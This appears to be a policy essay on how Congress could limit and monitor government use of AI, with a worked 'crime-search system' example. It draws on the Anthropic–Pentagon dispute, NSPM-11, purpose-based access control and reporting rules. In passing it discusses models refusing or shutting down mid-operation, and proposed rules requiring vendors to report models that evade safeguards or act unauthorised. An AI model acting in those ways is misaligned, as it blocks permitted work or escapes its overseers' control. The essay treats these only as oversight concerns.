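On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the court probably would.

The judges also disagreed about what kind of limit this was. Judge Lin found that the two restrictions existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The appeals majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. One of these incidents was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

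Congress should care about the difference between a refusal trained into a model and a written purpose limit. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of a military operation. A trained refusal could cause such a shutdown. Under a written limit, the software would keep running and the user would have to answer for the violation later. The written limit avoids the majority's objection only because it relies on the user to obey.

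A vendor's purpose limit lasts only as long as the customer cannot buy a nearly as good product without it. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and other companies did accept what Anthropic had refused. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and in May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with other AI firms for "lawful operational use" of their products.

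### Who should draw the line

The best argument for letting vendors set limits is that they know their own models. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave". This is persuasive for autonomous weapons, where the company mostly argued that its models weren't reliable enough, which might change as models improve. It is less persuasive for mass surveillance, because critics would worry more about a model that did it flawlessly, and a company has no special expertise in how much the government ought to know about its citizens.

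Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a system the military depends on. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Still, someone has to grant exceptions, and it is hard to see why that should be whoever is on duty at the company. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another vendor forbade the use of its model to investigate that vendor's own customers.

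One reason to let the executive decide how the system may be used is that commanders and investigators know their work, can respond quickly and serve under an elected president. The drawback is that the people who want to use the system would then set the limits on their own use.

Congress is slower than the executive, but it answers to voters and does not run the investigations itself. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, thinks Congress should set these limits and wants it to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. In a separate comment there, Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, also wants Congress involved, but reports concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by its rules. That is a serious worry about enforcement, but it is not a reason to have the executive write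 the rules instead, because officials who ignore a statute would probably not follow their own memorandum more strictly.

An approval could draw on what each party knows. The vendor would report what its model cannot do reliably, the agency would explain what it needs, and Congress would decide what the system may be used for. A vendor that disliked the decision could decline to sell.

### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

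On 5 June 2026 President Trump largely removed vendors from decisions about how AI may be used in national security work. Under NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on national security AI, agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

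The wording is less definite than that. According to Judge Lin's findings, Anthropic's contract terms gave it no capability to prevent anything. But few vendors will want to risk their contracts to find out whether a written restriction counts as such a capability. Agency heads may also grant exceptions lasting up to a year, but they must report these to two White House assistants within 30 days. Breaking Defense observed that the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos model and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for it.

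NSPM-11 also replaced NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum of October 2024. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a framework published with NSM-25 prohibited certain uses and marked others as high-impact, and the new memorandum has no equivalent. One of the prohibitions covered profiling or tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. It would have applied fairly directly to a search aimed at opposition donors, although a lawyer could have argued that the agency also suspected the donors of fraud and so was not targeting them "solely" for exercising their rights.

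The new memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Like "any lawful use", the ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law. The other two bans may add limits, but the memorandum does not define censorship or ideological bias. EPIC, a privacy group, also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens" when the law protects many non-citizens too.

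More detailed limits may return. The memorandum ordered officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days and to keep it close to the rules in Vought's memorandum where appropriate. Horowitz sees more continuity than change between the two presidents' policies.

The president ended the old prohibitions after about 20 months with a single sentence, without having to win a vote or show that they had done any harm. No one can enforce the new ones in court, because the memorandum expressly creates no rights. Limits that the executive sets for itself are useful while the president wants them, because thousands of officials can see what their superiors expect. But they offer almost no protection if the president changes his mind.

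### How older statutes have held and leaked

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits what soldiers may be used for. Anyone who wilfully uses the military "to execute the laws" without express authority can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutors have almost never brought a case, yet American troops have mostly stayed out of ordinary policing, probably because commanders and their lawyers take the rule seriously. But the exceptions are large. The Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against certain kinds of unrest, and the president largely decides when such unrest exists. Courts have also tended to find that indirect help, such as lending equipment, doesn't count as executing the laws. An agency could try the same argument with the crime-search system if it ran the searches itself and called the results "support" for another agency's investigators.

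The courts can also be slow. In September 2025 Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the administration had broken the act in Los Angeles, where it had sent National Guard troops and Marines in June. An appeals court put his order on hold within days.

An approval to deploy an AI system should not let the agency add to its own list of permitted uses. The Privacy Act of 1974 gives agencies that power over personal records. It generally forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's records without consent, but it makes an exception for any "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency writes its own list of routine uses, publishes it and waits 30 days for comments. Many agencies have listed the referral of possible crimes to investigators. A federal appeals court placed some limit on the exception in 1989, when it held in *Britt v.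 Naval Investigative Service* that a disclosure is not compatible merely because the recipient finds the record relevant. In most cases, however, the agency can still extend the permitted uses by publishing a notice.

Tax records have stronger protection. Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress rewrote after Watergate, keeps them confidential unless a specific exception applies. One exception lets an agency request certain information from the IRS for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The request must give the person's name and address, the tax period, the law at issue and the reason the information may be relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the information.

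In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use this exception for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, many times the number of defendants federal prosecutors charge in a year. The IRS supplied about 47,000. The statute required ICE to state a person's address before it could receive one from the IRS, but ICE evidently wanted the addresses in order to find people.

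A district judge declined to block the agreement itself in May 2025, and a panel of the D.C. Circuit declined again in February 2026. But in November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stopped the IRS from sharing addresses the way it had been under the agreement. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times, because ICE's requests had lacked proper addresses.

The ruling relied on section 6103's requirement that each request include a valid address. The judge could count the requests that lacked one, whereas she would have found it hard to prove that ICE had no real criminal investigation in mind. A purpose limit holds better when Congress ties it to a fact that an honest user would already have and an outsider can check. Even with such a limit, the ruling came after ICE had received the addresses.

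Congress considered purpose limits for AI in the *PREPARED for AI Act* (S. 4495), which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in June 2024. The original text barred agencies from buying AI for a high-risk use unless the contract limited the system to its "operational design domain", the conditions in which it is supposed to operate. It also let agencies suspend a system whose risks to rights or safety became unacceptable. A committee replaced that text in December 2024, and the bill never became law. Limiting a system to its design conditions is better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. It could keep a self-driving car designed for dry roads off ice, but it might not prevent the search of opposition donors, which could take place well within the conditions the crime-search system was designed for.

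### Software that asks for a purpose

Engineers can build part of a purpose limit into the system. With purpose-based access control, each record has a label listing its permitted purposes, and users declare a purpose with every request. The software refuses any request whose purpose the label does not permit. The purposes usually form a tree, where permission for one purpose also covers the narrower purposes under it. Someone investigating mortgage fraud can therefore open a record labelled for fraud, but someone investigating fraud in general cannot open a record labelled only for mortgage fraud.

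Purpose limits work well against mistakes and idle curiosity. If an investigator tries to open medical records for a mortgage case, the software blocks the request. But an official who wants to prosecute opposition donors can declare "mortgage fraud" as the purpose. The software accepts this because it matches a permitted purpose, and it cannot check the official's motive. Police can likewise enter a false reason when they search licence-plate databases.

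AI makes false declarations easier to produce. An official who had to invent a separate justification for each of 10,000 searches would once have given up, but an AI model can write them all in minutes. It can also give each one plausible details, so asking for longer explanations will not help much.

Requiring a record that somebody else created before the search, such as a bank's complaint or a case file that another office opened, helps more. The software can also compare the search with the declared purpose. A mortgage-fraud investigator rarely needs to upload a list of 50,000 names, so the system could hold such a request until the outside approver has seen where the names came from. A dishonest official could still get round these checks, but would have to forge records or recruit colleagues.

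### Results, upgrades and scale

A limit on searches does little if anyone may use the results. A list of people who probably lied on mortgage applications could interest an immigration officer, a hiring manager or a political campaign. The limit therefore has to apply to the results too, whoever holds them. In the tax case, for example, a Massachusetts judge ordered ICE in February 2026 not to use or share the addresses it had received. The limit also has to cover summaries, scores and any AI model trained on the results, because otherwise an analyst could delete the list and keep what it revealed.

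Investigators using the system for a permitted purpose will sometimes find evidence of a different crime. If they may always use it, they could cite mortgage fraud as an excuse to search the files for any other crime, but a complete ban might force them to ignore a murder. Congress could allow such evidence only for serious violent crimes and require the investigator to record how it was found. Without that record, an agency could use the result as a secret tip, then obtain the same evidence by other means and conceal the original search.

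**Upgrades.** AI models fit badly into O'Keefe's division between routine maintenance and riskier new uses. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports Judge Katsas's remark that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". Treating a new model as maintenance could allow a different system to replace the one Congress approved within months, while treating it as a new system would require Congress to vote every few months.

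The approval could let an agency replace the model once the new one has passed the tests that Congress saw and new tests for abilities the old one lacked. For example, a newer model might infer party membership from magazine subscriptions that the old one did not use. A new source of data or a new kind of output should require a vote, even if the list of crimes the system may be used to investigate stays the same. Adding medical records to a fraud search, for example, would change what the search reveals about everyone in it.

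A purpose limit should specify how many people the system may be used on, because ICE could have stated the same purpose for one person as it did for 1.28 million. In the mortgage example, a random sample of 25,000 applications would yield about 500 suspects. Prosecutors can handle that many in a year, so nobody would have to choose among them, and the other 975,000 applicants would keep their privacy. The agency would miss about 19,500 guilty people, perhaps including the worst of them, but prosecutors could not have charged those people anyway, and a small risk of detection would still deter some fraud.

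### Do tight limits block useful work?

Purpose limits certainly block some good uses, because nobody can list every good use of a general-purpose system in advance. Criminals can read the list too. If it permits investigating mortgage fraud but not fraud in small-business loans, some of them will switch to small-business loans.

Part of the answer is that the limit applies only to the AI system. Investigators could still pursue business-loan fraud as they do today, so the public would lose only a possible improvement. This answer weakens over time, because an agency that has let most of its fraud investigators go because the system does their work cannot easily return to the old methods.

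Overly tight limits can also lead operators to lie. If the list omits a use that everyone in the office thinks is reasonable, operators will declare it under the closest permitted purpose. After a year of harmless false declarations, a harmful one will look normal. So Congress should include the uses it would plainly accept and revisit the list on a schedule, perhaps alongside the annual defence bill.

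For most unforeseen uses, a delay of several months seems acceptable. A fraud that the system could have found in March can usually still be found in October, whereas a politically motivated prosecution can ruin someone long before a court corrects it. The hurricane victims cannot wait, but an emergency exception for saving lives would cover them. The exception would be hard to abuse if nobody could use the results to prosecute the people whose records the agency had searched.

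### A purpose clause for the crime-search system

A purpose clause might read as follows. As with the operator clause, the numbers are only illustrative.

1. *Permitted purposes.* Operators may use the system only to investigate offences on the attached schedule, which identifies each by its section of the criminal code. Every other use is forbidden, even if it would otherwise be lawful. If it is unclear whether this clause permits a use, the use is forbidden.
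2. *Forbidden aims.* Even for a scheduled offence, no one may select people for their political views, donations, religion, journalism or lawful protest, or by any criterion chosen as a substitute for these. No one may search a person's records in the hope of finding some offence.
3. *Named suspects.* Before searching for a named person, an operator shall enter in the audit log specific facts that point to a scheduled offence, with a document that someone outside the investigating office created before the request.
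4. *Searches without a suspect.* The system shall draw records at random from the whole national set of that type. It may examine no more than 25,000 people's records a year for any one offence.
5. *Results.* Agencies may use results only to investigate and prosecute the offence named in the search. The same limit applies to copies, summaries, scores and AI models trained on the results. Investigators may use evidence of another crime only if it is a violent felony, and shall record how they found it.
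6. *Changes.* The agency may repair faults, improve security and change the user interface. It may replace the AI model after the new one passes the tests submitted to Congress and further tests for new abilities. A new offence, data source or type of output requires an act of Congress.
7. *Emergencies.* If lives are in immediate danger, the agency head may authorise a search outside the schedule for up to 72 hours to find or protect the people at risk. No one may use the results to prosecute anyone except a person who caused the danger.

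Item 2 is the hardest to enforce because it depends partly on motive, though it is the easiest to defend in a speech. Items 3 and 4 would probably do more to prevent the search of opposition donors. Under these rules, an official could not name 50,000 donors without separate evidence against each, or limit a random search to those donors.

Item 3 would slow down honest investigators, who sometimes have a good hunch but no outside document and would have to start by ordinary means. A friendly official elsewhere in government could also get around it by sending a stream of accusations against people the investigators want to target. Congress could exclude documents from political appointees, but allies outside government could send accusations too. Someone would need to see figures on the searches by name to notice if most of the people searched belonged to one party.

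## Reports to Congress: what is reported, to whom and how fast

An agency's own staff are best placed to notice a slanted pattern in its searches. A reporting requirement obliges the agency to give specified facts to a named recipient by a deadline, so outsiders have a chance to notice the pattern too. O'Keefe proposes that Congress require more of these reports for riskier systems but leaves their details open. Whether Congress learns anything from the reports can depend on small differences in how the requirement is worded.

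### What a reporting requirement contains

Every reporting requirement needs a trigger, the event or date that makes a report due. "Any misuse of the system" is a poor trigger because the agency decides what counts as misuse. "Any search that began without a second approval" is better because the audit log records whether it happened. Congress should also avoid triggers that depend on the agency's own policy, since the agency could stop the reports by rewriting the policy.

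The content is harder to get right. A count of searches by district, for example, would reveal an official who searched only one hostile city. But suppose the official searched 100 named people in each of the 435 congressional districts, all of them opposition donors. The table would look perfectly even. To catch this, somebody outside the agency has to see a sample of individual log entries, including who made the accusation behind each search. (The agency should not report the party membership of the people it searches, because it would first have to compile a list of it.)

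A report should also go to someone who wants to read it. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, has the access and the staff, but the president can dismiss inspectors general. If the report goes only to a committee's chair, and the chair belongs to the president's party, the chair may not pass it on. The committee's senior member from the other party should receive it at the same time.

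A three-day reporting deadline is strict if it runs from the event, but loose if it runs from the date the agency "determines" that the event was serious, because the agency can take months to decide.

Secrecy can make a report ineffective even if it meets every other condition, because few congressional staff hold high-level clearances and members who read a secret document usually cannot discuss it in public. Congress can require an unclassified report and allow a classified annex for sensitive details. It then has to specify what the unclassified part must contain, or the agency may put everything embarrassing in the annex.

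Finally, a named official should certify that the report is accurate and complete, whether a person or an AI system drafted it. Completeness is harder to guarantee, since a report can omit 50 searches without containing a false sentence. To make completeness checkable, the official can certify that the totals match the audit log. The same official should sign a report even in a quarter with nothing to disclose, because otherwise Congress cannot tell whether a report is missing.

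### Regular reports, event notices and advance notices

A regular report arrives on a fixed date and is good for showing patterns, such as a rise in searches without a suspect. But it is slow: if the crime-search agency reports each quarter and has 30 days to write the report, Congress might not learn of a search made on 1 January until the end of April.

Event notices are faster, but they become useless when there are too many of them. If the agency sent a notice about each of the 20,000 suspects in the mortgage example, and staff spent ten minutes on each notice, reading them all would take about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two people. Event notices work better for events that should be rare, such as emergency searches.

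An advance notice must reach Congress before the agency acts, so it is the only kind of report that can prevent the action. It does so only if Congress can stop the action or the official fears the reaction. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, but President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

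A president can also bypass a waiting period, as arms sales show. The president must normally notify Congress of a large sale and wait before going ahead, but in 2019 the administration declared an emergency and skipped the wait for a group of sales to Middle Eastern governments. Congress passed three resolutions against sales in the group, and the president vetoed them. Congress could be in a better position with AI systems, because the default ban applies to anything outside an approval. If the approval permits a new AI model only after 15 days' notice, an agency that skips the notice has no legal permission to use the model.

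### How Congress learned to ask about autonomous weapons

Congress has introduced its most relevant set of AI reporting duties in stages, around a Pentagon policy called Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It regulates, but does not ban, weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, as well as some with less autonomy. In addition to ordinary testing, certain weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The under-secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages, joined by the research chief at the first and the acquisition chief at the second.

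The deputy secretary of defence can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Breaking Defense (2023) notes that the 2012 version allowed the same waiver. The Pentagon also became less open about the review. In 2019 it made a clear statement about past use of the process, but when campaigners against autonomous weapons asked about that history in early 2023, it said only that it couldn't comment on specific weapons. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop much the same answer (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

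Congress then used three successive annual defence acts to get information for itself. Section 251 of the act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made. The Congressional Research Service calls this a notification, whereas Basumallik and colleagues call it a briefing. The form is worth specifying in any statute, because a committee can file a written notice and compare it with the next one, but may have only someone's notes from a briefing.

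Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act added an annual report, through the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to send the committees a written, unclassified notice within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. A classified annex may follow. Section 1061 amends the permanent US Code, so it will outlast the annual reports unless Congress repeals it.

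Each act covered something the previous one had left open, and section 1061 has most of what a good reporting requirement needs. A signed decision, which is hard to dispute, triggers the report, and the committees get the reason in a form they can discuss openly. But they may not learn of a waiver until 30 days after it is granted, by which time a commander may have used the weapon.

It also has a gap that Basumallik and colleagues found. The notice gives the waiver's *expected* duration, and the section does not require another notice if the Pentagon extends it. The annual report might not fill the gap, because it may omit waivers from earlier years. Here is how an invented case could unfold:

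| Date | What the Pentagon does | What Congress must receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Waives the review for a new drone, for an expected six months | A written notice by 31 March |
| End of 2027 | Compiles the annual report | A report that includes the waiver |
| 1 September 2027 | Extends the waiver by three years | No new notice under section 1061 |
| End of 2028 and 2029 | Compiles the last two annual reports | Possibly nothing about this waiver |
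| 2030 | Still uses the drone without the review | Nothing, because the annual reports have ended |

A member who saw only the first notice would reasonably believe the waiver ended in September 2027. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress require an update when a waiver outlasts its stated period, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. An even simpler rule would treat each extension as a new waiver and list every waiver still in force in each annual report, whatever year it began.

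The sequence also depends on a document that the Pentagon controls. If the Pentagon shortened the senior review, it would need fewer waivers and would send fewer notices under section 1061. The 2024 law helps because it requires the Pentagon to report the change itself. A narrower definition of an autonomous weapon could also reduce reporting, by taking a weapon out of the annual report even if the weapon itself stayed the same. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon as a serious gap in the policy.

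A test of the 2024 law came in June 2026, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that month with concerns about a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons faster, compressed their testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon was still saying little about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

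The 90 days ended on 3 September. Tan was still treating the update as a future event in late July, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon issued it, although it may have done so quietly. If it met the deadline, it owed the defence committees an explanation by 3 October. The committees may therefore know something that the public does not, since a report to Congress is not necessarily published.

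### A committee that nobody has to announce

Under two other sections of the fiscal 2026 act, when Congress gets a report depends on the event that triggers it. Section 1533 required the Pentagon to set up a team by 1 June 2026 to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The team is due to finish the method by June 2027 and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching significant milestones, the first of which is setting up the team.

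Section 1535 required the Pentagon to create a more senior body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by 1 April 2026 to prepare it for AI that approaches or matches human abilities in all areas. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but the section does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone that the committee exists. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign as of 30 June that it had been created.

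They add, fairly, that this need not mean trouble. The committee could have been meeting since March. But if the Pentagon never formed it, the section would not require anyone to tell Congress until the report fell due, ten months after the deadline. Even a committee formed on time might meet only three or four times before then, and it has no staff or budget of its own. After January it will exist for 11 more months without having to report to Congress.

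In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth asking for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. An interested senator can partly make up for a missing reporting duty, as Gallego also tried to do. But a senator has to know what to ask about, and may lose interest or be voted out. Sending Congress a one-sentence notice that the committee had met would have taken the Pentagon almost no effort.

### Reports that start with the contractor

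An agency cannot report what its vendor has not told it. To address this at the Pentagon, Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

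Those companies would have to disclose their security practices and who can access their model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. They would also have to describe past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being told to. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days. Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

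A separate, broader bill, S. 4656, has the same two deadlines. Gillibrand introduced it in the Senate on 2 June as the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It has no $100 million threshold and applies to any company that supplies the Pentagon with a "frontier" model, meaning a large general-purpose model that the defence secretary has designated as significant for national security. That is probably the better test, since a small contract can cover an important system.

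The two bills also seem to start the seven-day clock differently. As Vincent describes the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the clock starts when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a company that is slow to decide this gets more time. Under S. 4656, it starts when the company discovers behaviour that official guidance lists or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". A company would find it harder to delay the clock under that rule.

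S. 4656 would give the Pentagon seven days after receiving a contractor's report to notify both armed services committees. Congress could therefore learn of stolen model weights up to ten days after the contractor discovered the theft, and of a dangerous flaw up to 14 days after its discovery. The bill mistakenly starts the seven days when the Pentagon receives a report "under subsection (b)", which covers guidance, although contractors report under subsection (c). A court would probably understand what was meant, but an official who wanted to delay might use the error as a reason.

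The bill also has an advance-notice requirement that would suit the crime-search system. At least 15 days before the Pentagon first used a category of "high-consequence" AI, it would have to tell the committees what the system was for, how it had been tested, what its safeguards were and who was accountable for it. These categories include some AI analysis of people inside the United States. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment, with a statement of the reason. Because the requirement applies to the first use of a category, the Pentagon could give notice of one system for analysing people and later deploy a much more powerful one in the same category without a new notice. An approval can avoid this problem by requiring notice for each system and each replacement of the underlying model.

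Neither bill is law.

### How well agencies comply

In 2014, The Washington Post counted 4,291 reports that Congress asked for from 466 agencies and other organisations. There seems to be no reliable government-wide figure for how many arrive late or never. A 2022 law required the Government Publishing Office to collect mandated reports on one public website, which should make missing ones easier to notice.

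The evidence from particular laws is discouraging. The Death in Custody Reporting Act required the Justice Department to collect data on people who die in jails, in prisons or during arrest, and to report to Congress by the end of 2016 on how to prevent such deaths. In 2022 a Senate subcommittee learned that the report would not be ready until 2024. With help from GAO, it also found that the department's data for fiscal 2021 had missed at least 990 deaths. Of the records the department had, 70% lacked some required information. The department depended on the states for its data and had changed its collection method, so the cause was probably poor administration more than concealment. The failure still matters here because the department is also a likely operator of the crime-search system.

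In response to a 2019 order, the White House budget office asked agencies that regulate AI for plans describing their authority over it. Stanford researchers looked for the plans in late 2022 and could not find them for 88% of the agencies they examined.

The public inventories of agencies' AI uses come closest to the reports an approval would need. Most civilian agencies must list their uses every year, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to list individual uses. GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 large civilian agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of the 20 had given complete information about every use. In another audit two months later, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses of AI listed by the Department of Homeland Security was not AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether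 they described AI.

In July 2025, GAO reported that 11 agencies' inventories had grown from 571 AI uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The totals alone don't show whether the agencies used more AI or kept better records.

These failures have different causes, and an approval can prevent some of them. States held the data on deaths in custody, and agencies compile inventories by asking their offices what they use. The crime-search system would log its own searches, so the agency could count them without asking anyone. Automatic counting would miss searches run outside the system, and it would not make an unwilling official send the report.

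The inventories also contain too little detail about each use. In December 2024 the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024) recommended a bill, H.R. 7532, that would have required a public "governance charter" for each high-risk AI system and for any that used records about individuals. The charter would have given the name and contact details of the official or officials responsible for the system's outputs and maintenance. It would also have listed audits of the system, described the decisions that relied on it and identified other agencies that used those decisions. Identifying those agencies would have helped to trace a list of suspects after it left the agency that made it. The bill died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

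By the mid-1990s, so many old reporting requirements had accumulated that Congress passed a law to end a long list of regular reports, some of which it later had to restore. Officials who write reports that nobody reads learn to write them carelessly. An approval should therefore require few reported items, and Congress should drop any from which it has learned nothing after two or three years.

### Whether Congress could understand what it received

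A critic might grant all of this and still object that Congress, which is gridlocked and unpopular, couldn't judge the reports.

O'Keefe proposes a new body, provisionally called the Congressional AI Research Office, so that Congress does not have to depend on AI testers who work for the executive, the branch it is supposed to check. The majority and minority parties would each have their own staff in the office, and a shared non-partisan group would do less political work. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would have strong protection. The office would examine proposed deployments, run some of its own tests and look for flaws in tests by agencies and outside firms. Some staff would hold security clearances, and members of Congress could try out prototypes on the office's secure computers.

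The obvious model is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to study new technologies and stopped funding in 1995. It produced about 750 studies under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. It had a good reputation for balance, but its major studies often took more than a year, which would be far too slow for a 72-hour notice. O'Keefe's office would examine particular systems instead of broad subjects, and each party would have its own experts.

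The partisan split is probably an advantage for the crime-search system, even though two teams could read the same figures and reach opposite conclusions. The most likely victims of a political search belong to the party out of power, so that party's staff have the strongest motive to read the reports closely. A neutral office might hesitate to accuse an administration. Minority staff, however, might read any uneven number as persecution, which is one reason to let both teams work from the same sample of log entries.

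O'Keefe designed the office mainly to evaluate proposals before a vote. The reports that come after a vote are often easier to judge. Deciding whether a new model can infer party membership from magazine subscriptions takes expertise, but a reader needs very little to see that 300 searches had no second approval, or that one official's office supplied half of the accusations. If Congress asks for facts like these wherever it can, ordinary committee staff could read much of the report, and the experts could concentrate on new models and test results.

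Expertise would not make Congress care, and O'Keefe concedes that the office he proposes is "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber". Congress closed the older office by cutting off its money, without repealing the law that created it. It could do the same to a new office, so an approval that relied on one could lose the best reader of its reports in a single budget. GAO, which already has its own technology-assessment team, could serve as a second recipient.

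### A reporting clause for the crime-search system

A reporting clause might read as follows, again with illustrative numbers.

1. *Advance notice.* At least 15 days before the agency replaces the AI model or gives another office access to the system, it shall send the recipients a description of the change and all test results. If it must replace a model at once to repair a security fault, it shall send them within 48 hours.
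2. *Event notices.* The agency shall send a notice within 72 hours of any emergency search, any written direction from the attorney general, any search without a second approval, and any change that disables a safeguard. The time runs from the event, or from its first appearance in the audit log if that is later.
3. *Vendors.* The vendor shall tell the agency and the recipients at the same time, within 72 hours of discovery, about any theft of the model, hidden means of access or unauthorised action by the system.
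4. *Quarterly report.* Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the agency shall report the number of searches, warrants and recommended prosecutions by offence and district. For searches of named people, it shall also count the offices and outside organisations that supplied the accusations. It shall report how many searches the second approver refused.
5. *Open matters.* Every report shall list each emergency, exception and unresolved fault until it ends. An extension counts as a new event.
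6. *Recipients.* The recipients are the chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's judiciary committee, the congressional AI office if one exists, and GAO. The agency shall send each of them the same text at the same time.
7. *Samples.* Each quarter GAO shall draw 400 searches of named people at random from the audit log. Cleared staff of both parties may inspect the entries on GAO's premises and compare them with public records of voter registration and political donations. They may not copy or disclose names. The agency may withhold an entry from an open investigation for up to one year.
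8. *Secrecy and signature.* Reports shall be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The unclassified part shall always state the number and type of events. The agency head and the official who compiled the report shall certify that it is complete and matches the audit log, including when there is nothing to report.

Item 7 is the most intrusive and would probably do the most to expose the search of opposition donors. If the two parties have equal support among the people investigators might reasonably search, a random sample of 400 should contain about 200 from each. A fair process would produce 240 or more from one party less than once in ten thousand samples, so such a result would need an explanation. The explanation might be innocent, such as a fraud ring in a town that votes heavily for one party, and the staff could check the entries for it.

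The sample is much less likely to catch a small abuse. If officials made ten improper searches among 20,000 in a quarter, a sample of 400 would have only about an 18% chance of including one, so it would usually miss a vendetta against a handful of senators. Congress could have GAO review every search of a member of Congress, a judge, a candidate or a journalist, though the agency would need a way to recognise those people without building a list of them for other purposes.

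Investigators would object that politicians might warn suspects. Item 7's one-year delay is meant to prevent that, but an agency could keep a case open to hide it, and some fraud investigations legitimately take years. After the first year, a judge could decide whether to keep the entry secret longer.

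## Having other AI systems write the reports

Compiling these reports would take a lot of clerical work, and O'Keefe suggests in passing that other AI systems could do it. A separate reporting system could check every search instead of a sample and notify Congress within minutes of a breach. But its reports would be only as reliable as the audit log it reads, and whoever controls its settings could make the reports too favorable.

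### One search, from log entry to report

Suppose an investigator asks the crime-search system to look for mortgage fraud by a named borrower. The investigator enters a case number, facts that point to the offence, and a bank's complaint as the outside document. Before returning any result, the system records all this in the audit log. It also records the names of the investigator, the second approver and whoever requested the search, the time of each step, and the version of the AI model.

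A few minutes later the reporting system reads the entry and applies the rules that need no interpretation. The investigator's certificate is current, and mortgage fraud is on the schedule of permitted offences. But the search began at 10:09 and the approver did not record a reason until 10:14, so the search started without a second approval. The reporting clause requires notice of this within 72 hours, and the reporting system can send it immediately.

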